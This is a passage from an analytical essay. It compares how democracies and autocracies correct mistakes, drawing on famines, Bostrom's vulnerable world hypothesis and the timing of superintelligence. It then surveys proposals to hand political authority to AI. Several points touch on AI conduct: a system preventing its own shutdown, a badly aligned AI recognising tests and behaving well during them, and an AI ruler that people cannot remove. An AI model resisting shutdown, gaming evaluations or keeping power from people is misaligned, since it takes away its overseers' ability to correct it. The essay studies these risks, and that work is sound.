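Some leaders learned the truth and said so. At a party meeting at Lushan in 1959, the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the Great Leap. According to a first-hand account in Time's *No Dissent*, Mao refused to hear warnings of famine, and Peng and his allies soon lost their posts. In January 1962, after the worst was over, the Party held a conference of some 7,000 officials. China Books Review (2026) reports that the head of state, Liu Shaoqi, criticised the Great Leap there and that another senior leader, Peng Zhen, called for self-criticism of Mao's mistakes.

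But the conference mostly blamed the weather and local counter-revolutionaries, and acknowledged only some deaths in isolated districts, according to The China Story's *The Mass Line on a Massive Famine* (2014). Foreign scholars had no clear indication of the famine's scale until 1981. China eventually changed course, but only after tens of millions of people had died, and Mao, the man most responsible, kept his position and launched the Cultural Revolution in 1966.

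India and China differed in many ways besides press freedom, so comparing them cannot show how many people a free press would have saved. The quota system could have killed people under an elected government too, but it is much harder to believe that an elected government with a free press could have kept it going for three years while millions starved.

### Famines under elected governments

Sen's claim is probably too strong as he states it. The usual counterexample is the Indian state of Bihar, where drought ruined the harvests of 1966 and 1967. *Famine Mortality, Rational Political Inactivity, and International Food Aid* (Plümper and Neumayer, 2007) calculates from official death rates that between 50,000 and 175,000 more people died than normal. Demographers distrust those rates, and some doubt that the rates show any famine deaths. *Democracy, News Media, and Famine Prevention* (Myhrvold-Hanssen,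 2003) also cites Bihar as evidence against Sen's claim.

Elections both delayed famine relief in Bihar and helped to bring it. The central government at first refused to accept how serious the crisis was, and the state government would not declare a famine before an election. The state government lost, and the new one declared a famine. About 2.5 million tons of grain then arrived, mostly as American aid. This total was roughly half of what the state had asked for.

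Plümper and Neumayer explain such delays by the cost of relief, which everyone else bears through taxes or higher food prices. If the hungry are few, a government may lose more votes by helping them than by doing nothing. Sen acknowledges that a famine typically threatens less than 10 per cent of a population, so the victims can rarely win an election by themselves. He thinks of democracy as public reasoning as well as voting, so his argument depends on other people caring about the hungry.

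To test their theory, Plümper and Neumayer examined 130 countries outside the rich world from 1972 to 2000.

| | Democracies | Autocracies |
|---|---|---|
| Share of countries | Slightly under a third | Slightly over two-thirds |
| Famines that killed people | 9 | 26 |
| Average deaths per famine | About 43,000 | About 82,000 |
| Deadliest famine | Sudan 1988: 250,000 | Bangladesh 1974: 1.5 million |
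| Average without the deadliest | About 17,000 | About 25,000 |

These raw figures give Sen only modest support. Democracies suffered about a quarter of the famines, not much less than their share of the countries, and most of the gap in average deaths comes from Bangladesh. The difference is much larger after Plümper and Neumayer adjust for income, population, civil war and food aid, with each additional point on a seven-point scale of political rights associated with roughly half as many deaths. But there are only 35 famines, so the result depends heavily on a few cases and on the choice of adjustments. The North Korean famine of the 1990s, which may have killed two to three million people, is missing for lack of data. Including it would have made autocracies look worse.

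Alex de Waal, a specialist on famine, finds a similar pattern in the World Peace Foundation's *Famine in the Dark* (2025), where he plots famines against a score for freedom of expression from zero to one. Very few famines strike countries with above-average freedom for their region. In his comparison of India with six other countries, every famine at a score of 0.5 or higher killed fewer than 100,000 people, except the one in southern Sudan in 1988.

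De Waal suggests that some of the exceptions occurred because the state could do little. This may apply to Malawi in 2002, where people starved despite pluralistic institutions, as Rubin (2008) emphasises in *The Malawi 2002 Famine*. In other cases the victims belonged to a minority with little political weight, or the authorities were targeting them, as de Waal says of Israel's conduct in Gaza. A free press and elections seem to protect the people a government has to answer to much better than they protect anyone else.

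*Democracy's Famine Prevention Record in Post-Colonial Africa*, a student analysis from the World Peace Foundation, found that only one of 22 African famines happened in an electoral democracy (Nigeria in 2016) and none in a liberal democracy. The record of liberal democracies is weaker evidence than it seems, because Africa has had few of them. The 22 famines occurred over about 2,500 country-years (one country observed for one year). If liberal democracies accounted for 100 of those and were no safer than other countries, there would still be a 41 per cent chance of finding no famine among them. Seventeen of the 22 famines also happened during wars, so peace may explain part of the apparent effect of democracy.

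### Economic growth

Some people accept that democracies avoid famines but think autocracies are better at making countries rich. The columnist Thomas Friedman, whom ProMarket (2018) quotes, praised China's one-party government for its ability to impose difficult but important policies. Lee Kuan Yew, who led Singapore through its rapid growth, held a similar view. Sen concedes that Singapore, South Korea and China after its reforms all grew faster than many freer countries. But Botswana, a democracy, also had one of the best growth records in the world, and in 1999 Sen thought the studies as a whole showed no clear relation between democracy and growth.

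Later work favours democracy. *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues, 2019) estimates that becoming a democracy raises a country's income per person by about 20 per cent in the long run. That is about 0.7 percentage points of extra growth a year over 25 years, which is valuable but far too small to prove or disprove from one country's history.

The main obstacle to such an estimate is that countries do not become democratic at random. Daron Acemoglu told MIT News that dictatorships tend to collapse during economic crises, so a new democracy often starts poor and spends several years recovering. In a simple comparison, the recession that brought democracy about would look like a result of it. He and his colleagues adjusted for each country's earlier income. They also used the previous four years of income to estimate how likely each country was to democratise, and compared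 countries that did with countries that "almost" did, as quoted in Equitable Growth's *Morning Must-Read*.

These methods account well for past recessions but less well for causes that are not reflected in past income. If a growing middle class demands elections and also starts businesses, economists may credit democracy with growth that would have happened anyway. The third method helps with this problem by using the way democracy spreads through a region in waves, although such a wave may also bring new trade and investment. All three methods give similar answers, which is encouraging.

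Growth in an autocracy also depends heavily on the ruler, which averages don't show. Marx and colleagues cite Jones and Olken's 2005 finding that when an autocrat dies, the new leader can change the path of the country's growth. An autocracy will therefore do very well under some rulers and very badly under others. In China, for example, the same party presided over both the Great Leap famine and some of the fastest growth in history.

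For catastrophes, this spread can matter more than the average. Suppose two countries both grow by 2 per cent a year on average, with annual growth following a bell curve. The standard deviation, a measure of the typical distance from the average, is 3 percentage points in the steadier country and 6 in the other. The steadier country's economy would shrink by more than 10 per cent in a single year about once in 30,000 years, and the other's about once in 44. Singapore's success is good evidence that an autocracy can govern well, but people choosing a form of government cannot know in advance whether an autocracy will give them a ruler like Lee Kuan Yew or one like Mao.

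### Mistakes that voters do not punish

Democracies also re-elect leaders who have made serious mistakes. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq, saying that it had weapons of mass destruction. Inspectors later found no stockpiles. The press reported this widely and voters knew who had ordered the invasion, but Americans re-elected George W. Bush in 2004, and British voters returned Tony Blair with a smaller majority in 2005. Some voters still thought the war was right, and others cared more about taxes or hospitals. Most of the people killed in the war were Iraqis, who had no vote in either country.

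Voters judge hundreds of decisions with a single vote, so a government can survive a disaster if people like the rest of its record. Voters may also draw too narrow a lesson from one disaster. Six years after the drought in Bihar, another struck the Indian state of Maharashtra, and some demographers think people died of hunger there too.

### Disasters that have never happened

Researchers can compare how governments handle famines because famines are fairly common. Plümper and Neumayer's data contain 35 deadly ones in about 2,400 country-years. But no two countries have ever fought a nuclear war, so there are no failures to compare between democracies and autocracies.

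A clean record also does not rule out a substantial risk. If a type of disaster has not occurred in 2,400 country-years, a standard statistical rule puts the highest plausible risk at about three in 2,400, or one in 800 per country per year. At that rate, a hundred democracies would together have one disaster every eight years on average. The same record is consistent with a risk close to zero. The calculation also assumes that the risk stays constant, which is doubtful when the danger comes from a new technology.

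The famine evidence helps explain how correction works, so people can ask whether it would work in a new case. Correction works best when a policy does a little harm before it does a lot. Popper favoured "piecemeal social engineering", in which people change one institution at a time, watch the results and adjust. A self-spreading vaccine does not allow this, because even a trial on one island might infect the world. Popper's method therefore gives a reason to vote against such a vaccine, and his case for elections is weakest where a mistake cannot be corrected.

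The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio extends the argument to AI. According to Democracy Digest's *How democracy can defend humanity against AI's catastrophic outcomes*, he thinks authoritarian governments are more likely to make unsafe decisions about powerful AI, because dictators trust their own interpretations too much and care most about keeping power. The Great Leap fits that description, but it is one case from a very different field.

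None of the autocracies in these studies was led by an AI. An AI that measured harvests by satellite would not have needed reports from frightened county officials, so it might have avoided one of the main causes of the Chinese famine. But Mao's own defence minister warned him in 1959, and nobody in China could make him act on the warning.

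## Mistakes that cannot be undone

An irreversible error is a mistake after which the people harmed can neither restore what was lost nor change course. Nobody could bring back the dead of the Great Leap famine, but the survivors did change course, and doing so earlier would have saved many lives. Popper's case for removing bad rulers depends on having time to change course, and in the vaccine example there may be very little. By the time people in one province begin to die, the virus has spread through the whole country, and a new government would face the same epidemic.

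Elections can still prevent an irreversible error by removing a reckless government before it makes one. The imperfect voters in the earlier example had a bad government a third of the time instead of half. If only bad governments risk the country's survival, these voters reduce the danger by a third.

Voters get misleading evidence about gambles that could end in ruin. A government that accepts a one per cent chance of ruin in return for some benefit will usually get the benefit, and voters will probably reward it. When such a gamble fails, it is too late for voters to learn from it.

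### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In his 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. His hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point give people capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade.

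The semi-anarchic default condition is roughly how the world works now. States cannot watch people closely enough to prevent every serious crime, even those that more than 99 per cent of the population condemn. No institution can reliably make states cooperate when their security is at stake. Many people want money, power or comfort, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

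He distinguishes four ways in which a technology could be a black ball.

| Type | How devastation comes about | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can cause mass destruction, and a few want to | Anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery |
| 2a | A few powerful actors have strong incentives to cause mass destruction | Whichever nuclear power strikes first escapes retaliation |
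| 2b | Very many people have an incentive to do slight damage, which adds up | Greenhouse gases warm the planet by 15 or 20 degrees |
| 0 | The technology has a hidden risk, and even people who cooperate well decide to use it | A physics experiment turns the Earth into strange matter |

Bad voting matters most in Types 2b and 0. A majority that profits from pollution may vote to continue it, and a well-informed majority could approve a self-spreading vaccine whose danger nobody had foreseen. Voting matters less in Type 1, because the attackers act without anyone's approval.

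Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

### Nuclear war

No nuclear-armed state puts a launch to a vote. In the United States the president alone can order one, partly because incoming missiles might leave only minutes to decide. The power to launch has not always stayed with the national leader. Bostrom cites Daniel Ellsberg's claim that for much of the Cold War, presidents delegated launch authority several levels down the chain of command. During the 1991 coup against Mikhail Gorbachev, the plotters at one point held all three Soviet nuclear briefcases. A nuclear war would therefore be weak evidence about the wisdom of voters, although in democracies they choose the leaders who build the weapons.

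Experts disagree widely about how likely such a war was. Bostrom cites one estimate, based on near misses, that the superpowers had a less than even chance of avoiding it. A 50 per cent chance of war, spread evenly over 45 years, is about 1.5 per cent a year. The political scientists Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller thought the probability was always very low.

Near misses could have served as the small harms that let people correct a policy before it causes a large one. But governments kept many of them secret, and historians learned of these only after the Cold War, when archives opened and officials talked. Even the publicly known danger led to only limited disarmament over several decades. Bostrom therefore doubts that states would cooperate in time against a new black ball.

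Giving one country an AI ruler would not remove this danger. The AI would face the same foreign missiles and the same fear of being struck first, unless it could make agreements with its rivals that human leaders cannot.

### An engineered pandemic

In the 1980s and 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to obtain weapons that could kill nearly everyone. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2024) thinks developing such weapons is probably far easier now. He also describes an experiment that accidentally made mousepox much deadlier, which raised concern that someone could do the same to smallpox.

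Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. One in a million is about 8,000 people worldwide. If each of them tried to release a pathogen and the police had a 99.99 per cent chance of stopping each attempt, there would still be a 55 per cent chance that at least one succeeded.

Scientists with good intentions could also cause a disaster. Suppose a hundred laboratories each discover how to make a dangerous virus, and each has a 2 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe to publish the method. The chance that at least one publishes is 87 per cent. Bostrom calls this problem the unilateralist's curse. Requiring the laboratories to vote would be much safer, because if their errors were independent, a majority would almost never choose to publish.

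A democracy can make that decision in advance by regulating laboratories. It could require background checks on staff, for example, or have a few closely monitored firms supply synthetic DNA instead of letting anyone buy a machine to make it. People also have time to isolate, develop vaccines and replace an incompetent government if a pandemic spreads over months, but not if it infects most people before anyone shows symptoms.

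### Building a superintelligence

In 1954 American scientists calculated that a new hydrogen bomb would explode with the force of about 6 megatons of TNT. It exploded with the force of 15 megatons, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not add to the explosion. During the Second World War, their colleagues had correctly calculated that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere.

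Bostrom asks what would have happened if the Manhattan Project's scientists had found a one per cent chance of igniting the atmosphere and had needed ten more years to settle the question. The project's leaders would have wanted everyone to wait, but they would also have feared that Hitler might not, so they might well have tested the bomb. He thinks a company racing to build superintelligence could face a similar choice between launching a system before it is safe and losing its lead to someone who will take a bigger risk.

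Companies and governments make this decision, and voters influence it mainly through the laws they support. Early failures will serve as warnings if AI improves in small steps and people can withdraw each faulty version. But people may be unable to reverse a mistake if a system can prevent anyone from switching it off, or if its owners can use it to stay in power. Nielsen adds that even a perfectly obedient superintelligence would be dangerous, because it would speed up the discovery of "recipes for ruin", simple and inexpensive ways for a few people to do catastrophic damage.

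Some researchers therefore want more time. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040. The plan would slow research, make AI companies more open, and spread power across more companies and countries. The group's researchers do not think people can prevent superintelligence altogether.

### The case for policing and world governance

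Bostrom first considers milder remedies. He thinks stopping all invention is unrealistic and would itself be a catastrophe. Slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones can buy time, but this fails if attack remains easier than defence. Halving the number of people who want to cause destruction might cut the Type 1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows whether causing devastation with a future technology would take thousands of attackers or just one.

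He concludes that a general defence requires two things the world now lacks. The first is preventive policing good enough to stop almost anyone who starts preparing an act of mass destruction. He imagines a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones around the neck. AI monitors the recordings and passes anything suspicious to a human officer, who can question the wearer or send the police. At $140 per person per year, this would cost less than one per cent of world output. The second is global governance strong enough to make states cooperate when the stakes are highest, for example by ordering them to dismantle their nuclear weapons and inspecting them for compliance. A single dominant superpower could provide this governance.

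If states waited for the danger to appear, they might have only hours or days to build such a system. Bostrom therefore suggests that they could build it beforehand and leave it mostly unused, though he admits that this risks "turnkey totalitarianism". He presents his argument as one reason for stronger surveillance and world governance, and leaves open whether they would be desirable overall.

None of this requires rule by AI. The policing would target only acts that nearly everyone condemns, so a majority could well approve it. The conflict with democracy would come if a majority later wanted to dismantle the system. If voters can repeal it, it will last only as long as they remain worried enough to keep it, but if they cannot, the people who run it are guardians in Dahl's sense.

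### Objections to the hypothesis and its remedy

The vulnerable world hypothesis is hard to test because it concerns every technology that anyone could invent. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, contrasts it with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that such ruinous capabilities are extremely unlikely ever to appear. He thinks people choose between the two largely on intuitions from their professions. His own example, which favours caution, is a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains. Fire might be unknown there until someone understood enough chemistry to start a fire, which could then burn across the whole surface. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable and warns against relying too heavily on governance.

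Faster invention might also be a defence. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, an essay on Bostrom's paper, points out that cheap vaccines or better protective equipment could defeat a bioterrorist without surveillance. Suppose an urn holds one black ball and the white ball that neutralises it. Drawing one ball at a time carries a 50 per cent chance of disaster, which drawing both together removes. This assumes that every danger has an antidote that arrives in time. Vaccine researchers have had more than a day after the first infection to save people, but some future weapon might leave only a day.

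The essay's other objection is more damaging. A world government tasked with preventing catastrophe would first have to stay in power, so it would have reason to crush dissent, block inventions that might strengthen its opponents, and keep the most powerful weapons and AI for itself. Special interests could capture it, as they capture existing governments, and it could then cause the kind of disaster it was supposed to prevent. Bostrom himself warns that a captured world government might never permit experiments with a better system, so its failure, like that of any bad singleton, could be permanent.

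He replies that building a careful system in calm times might prevent frightened governments from building a crueller one in a crisis. He also suggests designing the system to work only if several independent parties consent. But a regime that gained control of all those parties could use the whole system, so this design protects against one corrupt office much better than against a united government.

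Surveillance might even create more attackers. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković argues that totalitarian rule drives some victims to want civilisation destroyed. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who invites aliens to invade after Red Guards kill her father. A novel is weak evidence, but if one attacker is enough to cause a catastrophe, even a small effect would matter. Ćirković would rather map dangerous technologies in advance, so that governments could restrict specific research instead of watching everyone.

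In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) doubt that anyone can speak for humanity as a whole. They fear that emergency powers taken in its name would erode ordinary politics and serve a global security elite. Nielsen has similar worries but asks whether engineers could design surveillance that protects liberty and has strong outside oversight from the start. He notes that Apple and Google hold far more information about people than the East German secret police did, and he is surprised that they have done relatively little harm with it. But neither company has had the power to arrest its critics, as a world government would.

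### An invented comparison of two rulers

The argument for a ruler that nobody can remove is that it might make fewer irreversible mistakes, even though nobody could correct it. Invented numbers can illustrate what this would require.

Suppose a democracy has a 0.1 per cent chance of making an irreversible error each year. Suppose also that an AI ruler that nobody can remove has a 5 per cent chance of being badly wrong from the start, perhaps because its makers gave it the wrong goals. If it starts out sound, its chance of making an irreversible error is 0.01 per cent each year. A ruler that is badly wrong from the start counts as an irreversible error immediately, because nobody can remove it.

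To find the chance of disaster within T years, multiply together the chances of avoiding it at each stage and subtract the result from one:

Democracy: 1 − 0.999^T

AI ruler: 1 − 0.95 × 0.9999^T

The democracy could also wait. Suppose ten years of research would cut the AI's starting risk from 5 to 1 per cent, and the handover takes place then. For any T of at least ten years, the chance of disaster is:

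Handover after ten years: 1 − 0.999^10 × 0.99 × 0.9999^(T − 10)

| Years from now | Democracy throughout | Handover now | Handover after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 5.1% | 2.0% |
| 50 | 4.9% | 5.5% | 2.4% |
| 57 | 5.5% | 5.5% | 2.4% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 5.9% | 2.9% |
| 200 | 18.1% | 6.9% | 3.8% |

Handing over now is more dangerous over periods shorter than about 57 years and safer over longer ones. The two risks are equal at ln 0.95 ÷ ln(0.999 ÷ 0.9999) years.

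This result depends above all on the democracy's yearly risk staying constant. If people learned from near misses and cut that risk by 2 per cent a year, the democracy's total risk would never exceed 4.9 per cent, and an immediate handover would never become safer. If new weapons doubled the yearly risk to 0.2 per cent, an immediate handover would become safer after only 27 years. Nobody has good evidence for either assumption.

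It depends just as much on the assumption that people cannot remove a failed ruler. Many flaws that would be fatal in a ruler nobody could remove would be bearable in a government that voters could dismiss after four years. If people could detect and replace half of the badly wrong AIs before those AIs did lasting harm, the starting risk would fall to 2.5 per cent and the lines would cross after 28 years.

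The figures for the AI are also guesses. If its starting risk were 10 per cent, the lines would cross after 117 years. The yearly risk of 0.01 per cent assumes that the AI could prevent nine-tenths of the disasters a democracy would suffer. If half of those disasters would come from foreign missiles or pathogens that no national ruler could stop, the AI's yearly risk could not fall below 0.05 per cent. With the original starting risk, the lines would then cross after just over a century.

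The totals also don't account for when a disaster happens. A ruler that is badly wrong from the start ruins the whole century, while a democracy's error might come in its ninetieth year. The immediate handover is less likely to end in disaster by year 100, but it would lose an average of 5.5 of those hundred years to disaster, compared with 4.8 for the democracy. The handover would lose fewer years than the democracy only over periods longer than about 115 years.

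### The value of waiting

Waiting does well in the example because ten more years of democracy add only about one percentage point of risk, while the research removes four. Waiting also keeps both choices open, because voters could still decide against a handover after ten years, whereas a ruler that cannot be removed would not have to hand power back.

However, the delay helps only because of the research. If the research achieved nothing, waiting ten years would raise the hundred-year risk from 5.9 to 6.8 per cent. To offset that increase, the research would have to cut the starting risk from 5 to about 4.1 per cent.

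*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) gives a rule for how long to wait before deploying a superintelligence that would end all other threats to survival. Under this rule, waiting another year is worthwhile if the extra safety work raises the chance of a successful launch by a larger proportion than the background risk lowers the chance of surviving that year. If the launch risk, meaning the chance that the launch fails, falls at a steady rate s per year and the background risk is h per year, the best time to launch is when the launch risk has fallen to h ÷ (h + s). If the launch risk falls by 10 per cent a year and the background risk is 0.1 per cent a year, this threshold is about 1 per cent.

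The same reasoning applies to the hypothetical handover, except that the AI ruler lowers the yearly risk by only 0.09 percentage points. A fall in the starting risk from 5 to 1 per cent over ten years is a fall of about 15 per cent a year. If research kept reducing the starting risk at that rate, the best time to hand over would be after about 14 years, when it would be a little over 0.5 per cent. The total risk over a hundred years would then be 2.7 per cent, only slightly lower than with a handover after ten years.

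Binder also shows why a government might not wait that long. A government that fears for its own survival faces a higher background risk than humanity does. If it put that risk at 1 per cent a year, then under the formula it would launch even though the risk from launching was about 9 per cent, and everyone else would share that risk.

Some of the improvement could come from testing. A very good test, one that cleared every sound AI and caught four out of five badly wrong ones, would by itself reduce a 5 per cent starting risk to about 1 per cent. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, models tests that a system fails with a probability equal to its actual risk of catastrophe, and finds that they usually cannot distinguish a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one. Such tests still help to identify terrible systems, and he recommends that developers let the launch date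 depend on the results instead of fixing it in advance.

In the same paper, Bostrom makes the strongest case against long delays. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure most of what kills them. He compares launching it to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. If people now have 40 years left on average and would have 1,400 after a successful launch, launching raises average life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97 per cent. When he allows for safety research, the best delay is usually less than ten years, and often zero if the risk is already low. Under many assumptions, he favours developing the technology quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment.

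Bostrom states that these results count only the interests of people alive now, so they give no weight to the future generations who would never exist after an extinction. The 97 per cent threshold also treats a gamble with everyone's life as equivalent to a plan that would certainly kill 97 per cent of people and give the rest 1,400 years each. Very few people would accept such a plan. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls accelerating AI in present circumstances "abhorrent".

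Bostrom also lists ways a pause could backfire. Research might move to secret military projects, or a temporary ban might become permanent. Enforcing the pause might require a system of control that pushes the world towards totalitarianism, the same danger critics found in his earlier remedy.

But most of the lives in his calculation depend on building the technology and using it for medicine, which is a separate decision from making it the ruler. A country could use AI to develop treatments for ten years while its voters kept the power to refuse the AI's advice. Delaying the handover would then cause far fewer deaths than delaying the technology, though it would still cause some if an AI ruler would have prevented a war or a pandemic in the meantime.

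## Proposals to give AI authority, and who supports or rejects them

Few of the people who want AI to govern want it to replace humanity. In "Against Against Handover", an October 2026 essay, the blogger Scott Alexander separates two views that critics often confuse. Successionism is the view that AI should succeed humans as rulers of the Earth, even if that harms human interests. Handoverism is the view that human interests come first, but that aligned AIs in positions of control may serve them best. The technology writer Parekh (2026) writes in *AI* that Alexander finds handoverism plausible and that almost everyone in AI safety opposes successionism.

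Successionism has adherents. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes an essay by Ginevra Lily Davis that describes humans as "an intermediary step" on the way to AI. The paper also quotes Elon Musk, who called the spread of superintelligence to the stars "a great success condition for a biological bootloader" (a bootloader is a small program that starts a larger one). A successionist and a handoverist might want to build the same machine, but they would disagree about what counts as failure. The handoverist would call it the worst mistake in history if an AI ruler let humanity die out and filled the galaxy with happy machines.

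People also define handoverism differently. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, defines it as the belief that humanity should give an all-powerful AI ultimate control over the future of the species. Alexander's definition is much broader. It would include someone who wanted an AI to set interest rates without parliament being able to overrule it, since that AI would be in a position of control even though it would not be all-powerful.

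### Alexander's five versions

Alexander's essay sets out five ways to hand authority to AI. Parekh lists them as Kemalist AI, President Claude (Claude is Anthropic's AI model), Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God, and places them on a slider that starts with today's rule by humans. The most important terms of any such scheme are what the AI decides, which powers people keep, and whether people can end the arrangement. None of these is clear from the first four names.

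Kemalism was the programme of Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, who modernised Turkey under one-party rule. His party later allowed rivals, lost the election of 1950 and gave up power. But the Turkish army then used his legacy to justify several coups against elected governments. An AI guardian could likewise prepare a country for self-government and then leave, or it could stay in the background and step in when it dislikes the voters' choice.

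An AI given narrow authority could still hold it indefinitely. In political philosophy, a night-watchman state protects people from violence, theft and fraud and leaves the rest to them. An AI with only that job would make few decisions, but it would need enough force to stop any armed group, possibly including the government's own army. If it could stop the army, people could end the arrangement only if the AI agreed to give up power.

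Dividing power among several AIs helps only if they have different faults. Suppose each of three AIs has a 5 per cent chance of being badly wrong, and any decision needs two of them to agree. If their faults are independent, the chance that at least two are badly wrong is about 0.7 per cent. If all three are copies of one model, the chance is still 5 per cent.

The version called God gives AI the most authority. As Teslo quotes him, Alexander writes that if people built a godlike AI and were satisfied that it was fully aligned, he would rather let it choose its own direction and humanity's. He suggests asking it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". Once people decided to trust the AI, it would make every other decision. The instruction sets no time limit and reserves no power for people to take authority back. People would govern themselves only if the AI decided they should.

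Teslo thinks Alexander favours this version, though she is not certain she has understood him. His support also depends on the AI being fully aligned, so it does not commit him to obeying any existing AI. Someone could agree that a perfectly good and wise ruler should rule and still expect never to be sure they had found one.

Teslo asks how anyone could establish that the AI was benevolent. Suppose again that an AI has a 5 per cent chance of being badly wrong, and that every sound AI passes a test. If a badly wrong AI has a four in five chance of recognising the test and behaving well, a pass lowers the risk only to about 4 per cent, so people might be fully satisfied but hardly any safer. Alexander's condition also does not specify who must be satisfied, and a company's engineers could be convinced long before most citizens were.

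### Coherent extrapolated volition

An older proposal would have the AI work out what people want instead of relying on its own judgment. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers on AI safety, set it out in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He imagines a man, Fred, who wants a diamond in one of two boxes. Fred asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B, so a helper who knew this and wanted to serve Fred would give him box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition.

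The AI would estimate what all humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, had grown up together for longer, and "were more the people we wished we were". It would act where these wishes agreed and hold back where they conflicted. Yudkowsky wanted stopping the AI to require less agreement than making it act.

In the vaccine example, many parents who have lost children to the disease intend to vote yes because they want other children to live. Assuming the forecast is right, they would vote no if they knew what the virus would do. The AI would therefore block the release, overruling 60 per cent of voters on the basis of their own wishes. Unlike a national majority, it would probably also block a virus that turned dangerous only in a neighbouring country, because the neighbours' wishes would count too.

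Yudkowsky described the extrapolation as an "initial dynamic", a starting procedure that would give way to something else if extrapolated humanity preferred it. The replacement could even be ordinary democracy. But living people could not end the arrangement by voting, because the AI would follow the wishes they would have after more thought, which may differ from the ones they express. Yudkowsky considered adding a "Last Judge", one person who could look at the expected outcome and have a single chance to veto it on everyone's behalf before the AI began.

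People might want different things even after perfect reflection. Two people who knew all the relevant facts could still differ over how much freedom to give up for safety. This is less of a problem for preventing catastrophes, since nearly everyone wants to avoid dying in an epidemic. In ordinary politics, the AI might find so little agreement that it would do almost nothing.

The AI's conclusions would be harder to check than a two-year forecast about a virus, because nobody can observe what fifty million people would want if they were wiser. An AI with the wrong goals, or a president who controlled the AI, could claim that almost any policy reflected the people's deeper wishes. Yudkowsky later wrote that the scheme was too complicated to be the goal of the first advanced AI. He presented it as an ideal for a time when people know how to align an advanced AI very reliably.

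### *AI 2040*

Teslo considers *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's plan to delay superintelligence until 2040, the most concrete account of handing over power to AI. Delay is compatible with handover, because one can be very cautious about when to hand over power while accepting that someone eventually will.

A delay would allow more safety research, and it could also give people time to decide whether they want a handover at all, but only if somebody asks them. Teslo says she cannot see where most of humanity would give its consent. The project's plan to spread power among more companies and countries would stop one company from deciding alone, but twenty companies could still agree on a handover that their customers and fellow citizens opposed.

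### How common the idea is

Dean Ball, the head of strategic futures at OpenAI and a former White House adviser on AI, argues that the industry has already tacitly accepted handing authority to AI. He adapted *The Silent Consensus* (2026) from a lecture he gave at Harvard in October, and he states that the views are his own. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball says researchers expect AI to exceed human intelligence and so become better suited to running companies and governments. He says they agree "because people share the intuition that it is inevitable", not because they think it is good.

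A week before Ball's essay appeared, Teslo reported the same resignation. An employee of a large AI company told her that a permanent loss of human power was "not my preferred outcome", but that he saw no other option once superintelligence exists. He preferred it to everyone dying, which was what he feared most. He expects a handover and may do nothing to prevent one, but it would be misleading to say he wants it.

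Mills reported for Axios on 25 November, citing sources, that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. On this view, once AI can prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to let it do so becomes irrational or even unethical. It is unclear from the report how many employees think this or whether they are senior enough to affect company decisions.

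| Claim | Who reports it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Some Anthropic employees agree that humanity should often hand authority to AI | Mills | Unnamed people familiar with internal discussions |
| An employee building AI sees no alternative to rule by it | Teslo | One unnamed person |
| Some AI leaders privately fear that talk of handover is feeding a public backlash | Mills | Unnamed sources |
| 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community outside the companies holds some version of handoverism | Parekh, citing Teslo | Teslo's estimate |
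| The share is higher among people in core roles at the companies | Parekh, citing Teslo | Teslo's estimate |
| Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, expects a "handoff" | Parekh | A 2025 interview, on the record |

Teslo's percentages are best treated as guesses. She had moved to San Francisco only three weeks before she published, and the people she met in that time were not a random sample. Even if she had questioned thirty people chosen at random and 35 per cent had agreed, the true figure could easily have been anywhere from 18 to 52 per cent. The answer would also depend on how the AI's role was defined, because far more people might accept an AI that guards laboratories than one that arranges the world as it sees fit.

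Williams makes the related claim that handoverism is mainstream among effective altruists but strongly disliked by the general public. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and it has considerable influence in AI safety. If Williams is right on both points, the people best placed to bring about a handover are unusually likely to favour one.

### What the company leaders say

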